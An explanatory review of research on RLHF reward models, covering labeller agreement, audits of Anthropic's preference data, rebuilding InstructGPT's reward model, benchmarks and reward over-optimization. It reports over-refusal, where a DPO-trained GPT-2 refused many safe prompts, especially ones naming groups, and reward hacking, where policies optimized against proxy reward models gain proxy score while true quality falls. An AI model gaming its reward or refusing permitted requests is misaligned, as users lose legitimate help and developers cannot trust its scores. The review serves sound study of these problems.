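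The ceiling also varies by subject. *DualEval* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, includes a test of two newer reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. A proprietary model predicted the winner for 87.5% of 120 maths pairs but only 73.9% of 195 coding pairs, while a public model scored 70.8% and 57.3%. Applying the formula in reverse shows that 87.5% accuracy is possible only if two people would agree on at least 78% of the maths pairs, compared with 61% for the coding result. So a target accuracy taken from InstructGPT's mix of customer requests could be far too low for maths.

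### Do the results hold for other people?

The held-out labellers' similar preference for InstructGPT is one sign that the results generalise. For a second test, the team divided its training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 ± 0.9% for the group left out, against 72.4 ± 0.4% for the groups used in training. (The appendix to the NeurIPS version attaches these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

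The loss of about three points suggests that the reward models learned mostly shared preferences. But all five groups had passed OpenAI's screening, and the held-out labellers came from the same two vendors. Neither test involved people very different from the original labellers. Ouyang and colleagues call the held-out comparison preliminary and say it needs extending to broader groups.

The original labellers' demographics are known only roughly, because just 19 people answered the survey and one person's answer shifts most of the percentages by about 5 points. Those who replied came from ten countries, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The published results don't separate out the held-out labellers, so outsiders can't tell how much they differed from the others.

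Later datasets draw on a much wider range of people. Yeh and colleagues point to PRISM, a 2024 collection of preferences from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, as a step towards representing people whose preferences differ. Repeating InstructGPT's comparison with participants like these would be a far harder test than the original. They would probably still prefer the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3, because GPT-3 often failed even to attempt the task. Disagreements over tone, politics or when to refuse could more easily change the result of a comparison between two assistants that both follow instructions.

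Recruiting a broader group of labellers may also make the reward model harder to train. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on collecting preference data for reward models, the researchers mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, and the reward models tended to learn spurious cues such as text formatting. The researchers had more success when they first wrote down what each preference was about, which let them avoid combining conflicting pairs. InstructGPT's single score per answer doesn't include such a description.

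### Audits of Anthropic's comparison data

Nobody outside OpenAI can check InstructGPT's labels, so auditors have turned to Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that people had used it to train more than 200 models by late 2024. Errors in the dataset would affect many attempts to replicate RLHF, though they reveal little about the labels OpenAI collected from screened contractors.

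Two audits with very different methods each cast doubt on about a quarter of the labels. In one, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaged their scores. For about 25% of pairs, the average score was higher for the answer that the crowdworker had rejected, even though the models had trained on that label. GPT-4's choices matched the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores agreed with it most strongly, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where the scores contradicted it most strongly.

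In the re-labelling by Yeh and colleagues, a majority of the three lab members preferred the rejected answer in 25% of cases and judged both answers bad in another 25%. They therefore confirmed the original choice in at most half of cases. With 160 pairs, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Some of the labels look like plain mistakes. For example, when a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities, the crowdworker chose an answer that kept discussing board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. But at least a quarter of labels would look wrong even if nobody had been careless. If two people agree 63% of the time, the ceiling formula implies that 25% to 37% of labels go against the popular choice. Yeh and colleagues found that their own annotators disagreed mainly because they had different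 thresholds for the same criterion (37%), used different criteria (29%) or were judging subjective questions (28%). It is therefore misleading to call all of these labels errors.

Auditors who use an automatic judge face the same problem. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked GPT-4 four times to choose between the answers in each pair. They kept pairs on which it made the same choice at least three times, unless the preferred answer was toxic, the answers were identical or one was empty. Where GPT-4 consistently disagreed with the crowdworker, they used GPT-4's choice. A reward model that scores well on the cleaned set has therefore learned to agree with GPT-4, but not necessarily with people.

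Chehbouni and colleagues audited 4,200 preferred answers that the dataset treats as the harmless choice. They found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question, and 43.7% were harmful. The researchers labelled each answer only once, so the audit has no agreement rate.

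They also trained three older models on the data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing after training on the helpful portion alone, but after training on the full dataset it refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of these may have been confused answers. Removing prompts that contained identity terms lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts to 23%, which suggests that the model had partly learned to treat the names of groups as signs that a prompt was unsafe.

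Bai and colleagues acknowledged that asking workers to choose the more harmful answer left their models with no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. They recommended having workers choose the least harmful answer instead, but in early trials, workers who had to provoke the model and then make that choice sometimes got confused and made errors.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a newer audit, reports a much lower rate of harmful preferred answers. GPT-4o-mini checked 49,388 of Anthropic's pairs and flagged only 6.6% of the preferred answers as unsafe. Some of the gap arises because Chehbouni and colleagues sampled only the harmlessness portion, and the rest may come from the judges' different standards for what counts as unsafe. Most of the rejected answers (87.2%) were also rated safe, and many had lost only because they were less helpful. Keeping only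 the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one left 8% of the data.

### Does cleaning the labels help?

Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on the most doubtful labels did worse than guessing on validation data, and that flipping those labels improved it. Yeh and Li (*Clean First, Align Later*, 2025) tested the same idea and 12 other cleaning methods on finished assistants. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each version of the data and scored the resulting models' answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

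| Treatment of Anthropic's data | Average score | Win-or-tie rate against no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | – |
| Flip labels that reward models trained on the data oppose | 5.25 | 52% |
| Remove those pairs instead | 6.33 | 68% |
| Remove pairs that most of six public reward models oppose | 7.29 | 70.5% |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts, ignoring labels | 6.72 | 76% |

Flipping the doubtful labels lowered the assistant's average score, so the benefit that Wang and colleagues found for reward models did not extend to the assistant. Removing those labels generally worked better across the study's four datasets. Yeh and Li explain that flipping a label does not help when both answers are bad or the prompt is too vague to answer well.

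Keeping only complex prompts, the method in the last row, produced the highest win-or-tie rate without any check of the labels, so some of the benefit of cleaning may come from better prompts. The small differences are also unreliable. When Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs by the method in the third row, the average score went up and down between 5.93 and 6.33 with no clear trend. They also note that there is no ground truth for which labels are wrong, so they could measure only the effect on the trained model.

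Replacing the human labels altogether also seems to do little harm on this dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports experiments in which a model with 125 million parameters re-labelled the pairs and a model ten times larger was trained on the new labels. The larger model scored 65.9% on an accuracy measure based on a separate reward model, compared with 64.4% when trained on the human labels. Using only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident raised the score to 67.7%.

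## Can the reward model be rebuilt from the published description?

A team with its own rankings could build something close to InstructGPT's reward model from the paper alone. Ouyang and colleagues give the loss, the model's size, the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. But they leave out some details that affect the scores, and they describe different starting models in the main text and the appendix.

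### From rankings to batches

Each of the 33,207 training prompts has four to nine ranked answers, which gives between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit after a single pass.

In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. Shuffling spreads those pairs across the training run, so the model is trained on the same answer in up to eight separate updates, and one pass over the pairs is similar to eight passes over the answers. After the first few updates, the model can lower its loss by memorising answers without learning what makes an answer good.

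The team therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together in one batch element. The model scores each of the nine answers once, and one update uses all 36 pairs. If the nine answers start with equal scores, every pair pushes its winner's score up and its loser's down equally. The top answer wins all eight of its pairs and gets the strongest push up, the fifth wins four and loses four, so its pushes cancel out, and the last gets the strongest push down. One update moves the whole ranking in the right direction, and the model doesn't see those answers again. By the team's count, this also takes nine forward passes (runs of the model over a text) instead of 36.

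Each batch held 64 prompts and therefore at most 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. At that batch size, one pass over the data takes about 519 updates.

The loss averages over the pairs from each prompt, so a pair from a ranking of nine answers has a weight of 1/36 and a pair from a ranking of four has a weight of 1/6. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, prompts with more answers would otherwise dominate the loss. The team dropped tied pairs, but the published formula doesn't specify whether to divide by the original number of pairs or the number left, so anyone writing the code has to choose.

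### Size, starting point and scale

All of InstructGPT's policies, including the 175B one, were trained with a single reward model with 6 billion parameters. A 175B reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This mattered because the reward model also supplies the starting weights for PPO's value function, which predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will receive. A 175B value function would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

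In the main text, Ouyang and colleagues say the reward model started from the SFT model. According to the appendix, the final version started from a 6B GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". Two of the nine, DROP and QuAC, are also benchmarks the team used to test InstructGPT, although only the reward model's side of the system trained on them. Starting from GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results, so the discrepancy probably does little harm, but a reader who follows the main text will build a different reward model from the one used for the published results.

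According to the appendix, changing the learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ by up to 50% made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly overfitted the reward model.

Shifting the scores so that the demonstrations average zero does not set their scale. In OpenAI's 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1. Huang and colleagues found that the project's code did this both before and after reward model training. InstructGPT's description mentions only the shift. The scale matters in the reinforcement learning stage because, if one team's reward model spreads its scores twice as widely as another's, a KL penalty with the same $\beta$ is in effect half as strong.

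### Rebuilding the reward model for summaries

The closest public test is the reward model that Huang and colleagues trained for their reproduction of the Reddit summarisation work. For the original, Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, then kept the reward model that did best on validation data. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate and reported the average of four seeds, so their figures are closer to the result of an ordinary run.

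| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit summaries | 62.8 ± 0.2% | 66.9 ± 0.3% | 68.9 ± 0.4% |
| Accuracy on news summaries | 62.7 ± 1.3% | 66.5 ± 1.0% | 68.6 ± 0.3% |
| Least and most accurate labelling batch (Reddit) | 50.8%, 77.1% | 58.8%, 75.7% | 63.4%, 77.1% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | About 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 1.66 | 1.36 | 1.91 |

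The figures after ± are standard deviations across the four seeds. They are small for overall accuracy, which suggests that the choice of seed has little effect on it.

The reproduction's results match the original fairly well. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their 1.3B reward model was 62.4% accurate on news summaries and their 6.7B model 66.5%, although neither had trained on news. The Reddit results have no single original figure for comparison. The original 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers on 70.8% of pairs from a small supervised model and 62.3% of pairs from a larger RLHF model, and the reproduction's 68.9% falls between the two.

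Accuracy varies much more between batches of labels than between seeds. On one batch the 1B model did no better than chance, and on another it was right 77% of the time, ahead of both larger models. The batches differ in which sources of summaries they compare, such as one model's summaries against another's. The training data contains 47 such pairings and the validation data contains 241. Some pairings are much harder to judge than others, for people as well as for models. A team that tested its reward model on only one or two batches could easily conclude that the method had failed, or that it worked far better than OpenAI had reported.

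Even the amount of training data is uncertain. Stiennon and colleagues documented 64,832 comparisons when they released the dataset. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 from the same release, and *Llama 2* lists 176,625, presumably because it also counts evaluation data. The documentation says that batches 3 to 10 were the original training data and that later batches are "primarily evaluation", so Huang and colleagues may have used some labels that the original reward model was not trained on. The effect is probably small, since Stiennon and colleagues estimate that doubling the data adds about 1.1 points of accuracy, which implies about half a point for 43% more data.

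If the reward model is well calibrated, labellers should prefer the higher-scoring answer in about 88% of pairs whose scores differ by 2 points. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the score difference but didn't follow the predicted curve closely, probably because the validation data is varied. PPO uses the score itself as the reward, so poor calibration could distort the policy's training even where the reward model ranks answers correctly.

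The 1B model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Huang and colleagues conclude that it had learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's. But it predicted people's choices better than chance, and the next larger model agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73% of pairs, so the 40% figure is hard to interpret and needs checking before anyone builds on it.

The same team compared these reward models with DPO, which implicitly scores each answer as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi^{\text{SFT}})$. DPO's scores predicted labellers' choices less accurately at all three sizes. One reason the team suggests is that DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to change a score, while a reward model can change its score through its last layer.

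### Details that were only in the code

A reward model produces a number at every token, but only one of these is the score. Ouyang and colleagues describe a model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, but they do not say at which token to read it. Huang and colleagues read it at the end-of-text token, which marks the end of each answer. Their training loss applies only there, so the numbers at other tokens mean little and are almost always negative. In one of their examples, a summary ends with the words "leave me alone?". The number is −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token, so a program that read the score two tokens early would rate a slightly good summary as bad.

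It is easy to read the reward model's score one position too early. Programmers add padding tokens to make the texts in a batch equally long, and Huang and colleagues find the end of an answer by taking the position just before the first padding token. But many programmers also use the end-of-text token as padding. This method would then treat the answer's own end-of-text token as the first padding token and read the score from the last word instead.

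The reproducers give conflicting accounts of where OpenAI read the reward model's score. Huang and colleagues wrote in a 2023 blog post that OpenAI's summarisation code reads it at the position before the end-of-text token, but in the 2024 paper they describe Stiennon and colleagues as reading it at the token itself. Either position should work as long as training and scoring use the same one, but reward models that use different positions are not interchangeable.

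The random starting weights of the last layer are a less serious case, and the supposed typo in the original paper may not be an error. Stiennon and colleagues printed the distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the model. Huang and colleagues gave the code's version as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/\sqrt{d+1})$. The second number in this notation is usually the variance. A variance of $1/(d+1)$ equals a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, so the two versions agree if Huang and colleagues meant a standard deviation. Someone who took Stiennon and colleagues' number for a standard deviation would start a model of width 2,048 with weights about 45 times too small.

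### High accuracy on "low-confidence" labels

Each Reddit comparison in the validation data comes with a confidence value between 1 and 9. Huang and colleagues' 6.9B reward model was right on 76.5% of pairs with a value of 9 and 79.5% of pairs with a value of 1. One would expect higher accuracy at 9 if labellers were surest about the easiest pairs. Huang and colleagues called the result interesting but didn't explain it.

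A value of 1 probably means that the labeller was sure the first summary was better, not that the labeller had low confidence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, labellers used a nine-point scale for how confident they were that summary A was better than summary B, "or the converse". This suggests a scale with one summary at each end and indifference in the middle, so 9 would mean that the labeller was sure the second summary was better. It would also explain why the results include no pairs with a value of 5, since every comparison used for training or testing needs a winner.

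Rearranged by distance from 5, the 6.9B model's results form a simple pattern:

| Distance from 5 | First summary preferred | Second summary preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.5% (value 1) | 76.5% (value 9) |
| 3 | 71.8% (value 2) | 70.4% (value 8) |
| 2 | 67.4% (value 3) | 65.5% (value 7) |
| 1 | 58.9% (value 4) | 58.1% (value 6) |

Accuracy also falls steadily from both ends towards the middle for the two smaller models. Meta found the same pattern in *Llama 2*, where the labels have a clear meaning. The helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where annotators called one answer "significantly better", and on 54.7% where they called it negligibly better or were unsure.

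The documentation that Stiennon and colleagues released with the data never explains the scale. Its sample record gives the choice as 1 and the confidence as 8. If the summaries are numbered from 0, as is usual in code, the labeller chose the second one. That fits a two-ended scale, but it would also fit an ordinary confidence scale. Anyone with the dataset could find out which kind was used by checking whether values of 1 to 4 always go with the first summary and values of 6 to 9 with the second.

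Misreading the scale could seriously harm a rebuilt reward model, and one sentence of documentation would have prevented it. A team that discarded values below 5 as unreliable would lose every pair in which the labeller preferred the first summary, including the clearest ones. If a team instead weighted pairs by their value, confident choices of the second summary would count the most and equally confident choices of the first would count the least.

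### Which training claims have held up?

Later work supports the advice to train for a single epoch. Meta's team trained its reward models on more than a million of its own comparisons, and *Llama 2* reports that training them for longer could also lead to overfitting. The claim about shuffled pairs has been tested less. Meta collected one pair per prompt to get more varied prompts, and Huang and colleagues also worked with pairs, so neither team had rankings of nine answers to shuffle.

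The gain from larger reward models has replicated well. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that each doubling of model size adds about 1.8 points of accuracy. In the reproduction, accuracy rose 6.1 points from the 1B model to the 6.9B model, or about 2.2 points per doubling. *Llama 2* reports the same trend, and its reward models were still gaining accuracy from more data when the project ended.

A reward model can score higher on average and still make new mistakes. In one test by Stiennon and colleagues, the 1.3B reward model preferred a post's title to the same title repeated twice in 85% of cases, while the 6.7B model did so in only 58%.

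The instability of very large reward models looks more like a problem with OpenAI's particular setup than a general limit. *Llama 2* gives a learning rate for a 70B reward model and reports no such instability, though this isn't a direct test because OpenAI's model was more than twice as large, at 175B. Unlike OpenAI, Meta started its reward models from chat model checkpoints. Meta's reasoning was that a reward model without the chat model's knowledge might reward invented facts. InstructGPT, by contrast, used a 6B reward model to score a policy almost 30 times its size.

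#### Noisy labels

The findings on noisy labels seem to conflict. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing the labels their labellers were less sure about made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out workers who agreed less with others didn't help either. But Wang and colleagues, working with Anthropic's data, found that the most doubtful fifth of the labels was harmful.

The two teams meant different things by a doubtful label. For OpenAI, it was one where the labeller reported a weak preference, which is still some evidence about which summary is better. For Wang and colleagues, it was one that contradicted the average scores of ten reward models, so it may be wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained on the next fifth of the data, where the ten models scored the answers almost equally, accuracy was about 50%, so those labels were useless on their own but not harmful. OpenAI also trained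 its labellers more closely, which probably left fewer errors to remove.

Wang and colleagues also found that the clearest labels can cause overfitting. When they trained on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, the training loss fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose. Label smoothing helped. This technique treats each label as if it had a small chance $\alpha$ of being wrong:

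$$\ell = -(1-\alpha)\ln p - \alpha \ln(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the chosen answer. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the loss is lowest when $p$ is 90%, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. The loss rises beyond that, so training doesn't push the scores further apart.

#### Margins

InstructGPT's loss treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Meta's team changed this by adding a margin $m$, which is larger when annotators report a stronger preference:

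$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(s_w - s_l - m)$$

When the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.0, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, which is the original loss for two equal scores. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart. *Llama 2* reports that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. With the margin, however, $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ no longer estimates the probability that a labeller prefers the answer scored $s_w$, and the wider spread of scores makes a fixed KL penalty weaker relative to the reward.

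Wang and colleagues also report that margins clearly help. They set each margin automatically from the average score difference across their ten reward models. If the ten models oppose a label, the margin is negative, and the loss penalizes the new model only slightly for disagreeing with that label. The margins may therefore work partly by correcting noise. In the printed formula, however, the margin is outside the $\sigma$ function, where it would not affect training because it doesn't depend on the new model's parameters. This is presumably a misprint, which outsiders can check because the team released its training code.

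*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) likewise reports better accuracy from margins based on a reward model's own confidence, which avoids the cost of asking people for ratings. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, 2025) proposes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. With DPO, this method produced better answers than other margin methods, whether the strength labels came from existing scores or from a language model. The trained model also became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but only with labels from existing scores.

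## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better assistant?

A more accurate reward model usually produces a better assistant, but only up to a point, and the link is weaker for reinforcement learning than for simpler uses of a reward model. Better labels, larger reward models and margins are all meant to raise accuracy on preference pairs held out of training, but developers care about the policy. The direct test is to train a policy against each reward model and have people judge the answers. This is far too expensive to repeat for every candidate, so most teams rely on held-out accuracy or a public benchmark.

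### How a benchmark scores a reward model

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first benchmark for RLHF reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of 2,985 prompts covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with one good answer and one bad one, so a reward model that guesses gets about half right.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations that had not appeared in other tests. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

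To build a test item on following precise instructions, the team took a user's prompt and added a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". Language models wrote answers, and a program checked which ones met the constraint. The team kept one answer that met it and three that didn't, then checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't otherwise spoiled the answer. The reward model scores each of the four answers separately and gets the point only if the right one scores highest. If the right answer scores 1.2 and the wrong ones score 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, the reward model gets no point, although it scored the right answer above two of the three wrong ones.

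The other five domains are factuality, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. A ties item has several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

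Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. The highest-ranked model in the paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, eight were trained for two epochs. This weakens the usual advice to stop after one epoch, at least for newer models and data.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

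The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which works without changing the language model. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, and found that benchmark scores predicted the results well. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same tendency for code and maths. *Cheems* (2025) compared 26 Chinese reward models and found that a benchmark labelled by people predicted best-of-32 results better than versions labelled by GPT-4o.

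The prediction is much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained an 8B policy against 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones, as long as they suited the policy. The team reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later decline.

| Study | Reward models | Method | Judge of the results | Correlation with benchmark score |
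|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven public benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine public benchmarks | Rough signal among weak reward models only |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | PPO | Another reward model | 0.64 |

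Only Frick and colleagues used human judges. Each of their nine reward models scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the team used each model's scores to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, then compared the nine resulting policies. The best and worst policies ended up 44 points apart, so people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340B parameters).

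Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes better than any other type of measure that Frick and colleagues tried. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. But a correlation of 0.77 from nine policies has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared many measures on the same nine. They had also picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and even a useful benchmark can fail to predict the votes when the scores cover such a narrow range.

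In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models of varying quality by flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and measured how much of the possible improvement a policy kept when it trained against one of the other nine instead. More accurate reward models produced better policies on average, but models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. Accuracy predicted results better when the test had more answers per prompt, which supports the four-answer format of RewardBench 2.

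Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, that extra reward model accuracy can make the policy worse. They trained small T5 models with PPO to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different points in training. Moderately accurate reward models produced policies with better relevance, factuality and completeness than the most accurate ones. However, the judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 70% to 78%, about the same as the best reward models under test. With judges this unreliable, the experiment can't establish that extra accuracy does harm.

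### How an accurate reward model can slow training down

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it scores answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread across the answers the current policy is likely to generate.

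Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.2 |

A ranks all three pairs correctly. B puts the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 67%. The variance is about 0.00007 for A and 0.19 for B.

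In the simplest form of policy gradient training, each answer has an adjustable number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. One step changes each logit by the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With A, the good answer's logit rises by $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.51-0.50)=0.003$. With B, it rises by $\tfrac{1}{3}(1.0-0.4)=0.2$. After one step, the policy trained with A gives the good answer 33.4% of the time, and the average true quality rises from 0.500 to 0.501. The policy trained with B gives the good answer 40.3% of the time, and the average true quality rises to 0.547.

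Multiplying A's scores by 50 would fix this example, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But a single rescaling doesn't help if the scores vary widely overall and hardly at all among the answers the policy writes. The researchers proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

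They tested the idea on a 2.8B Pythia policy, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. One reward model, trained only on the policy's own answers, was 66% accurate on such answers and 63% accurate on answers from other models. Another, trained only on other models' answers, was 59% accurate on the policy's answers and 76% accurate on those from other models. The second would score much higher on an ordinary benchmark, but it had half the reward variance (0.31 against 0.63), and reward models of this type trained the policy poorly.

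Across six reward models, the improvement in true quality after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly a result of the design, because the researchers deliberately gave one perfectly accurate model a low variance. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy mattered more in longer training. For the first couple of epochs, training with less accurate reward models sometimes improved quality more than training with the true standard, but the gains then levelled off sooner and could reverse.

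### Do the rankings transfer to other models?

A benchmark gives each reward model a single rank, regardless of the policy it will train. But when Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, the best reward model varied with the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance in its rewards for every policy. The rewards it assigned rose the most during training, but without a matching gain in true quality.

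Malik and colleagues found that PPO results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models or had trained on different kinds of prompts. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. The team therefore advises developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

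*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports only weak correlations between reward model rankings and the quality of the policies trained with PPO. The correlation was 0.37 for rankings from the new benchmark, compared with 0.03 for Chatbot Arena and 0.14 for PRISM, two older preference collections. The new benchmark tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, so the older collections may better predict general quality. The policies that Malik, Frick and Wen trained with their colleagues all had 8 billion parameters, and none was close to the leading assistants of late 2026. A high rank is a reason to try a reward model, but the developer still has to train a policy with it to find out whether it works.

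### The over-optimization curves

The studies so far mostly compare reward models after a fixed amount of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as optimization against one reward model continues. Paying people to judge thousands of checkpoints would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI team used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as a "gold" standard, treating its scores as the true quality of an answer.

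The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two curves fit the gold scores well, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

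$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d)$$

$R$ is the optimized policy's average gold score minus the starting policy's, in units of the gold scores' standard deviation. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the answers improve early on, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain as the policy moves further from its starting point. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope would be infinite.

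The best-of-n curve is the easier one to work through. Its slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which are round numbers for illustration and not the paper's estimates. The peak is then at $d = 2.5$, with a gold score of 1.25. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives the number of answers needed:

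| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, choosing from 16 answers gives 79% of the maximum gain. Getting the rest takes almost 90 times as many answers, and using many more than that makes the result worse. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$.

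Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which makes the reinforcement learning peak later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

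The fall in true quality must come from systematic mistakes that the proxy makes on answers unlike those it trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learned to reward length because longer answers were better in its training data. Random error in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall. If a proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger optimization would still raise the true quality, though by less than the proxy predicted.

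The most awkward result for InstructGPT is that the KL penalty worked like early stopping in these experiments. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

### Which parts of the law have reappeared?

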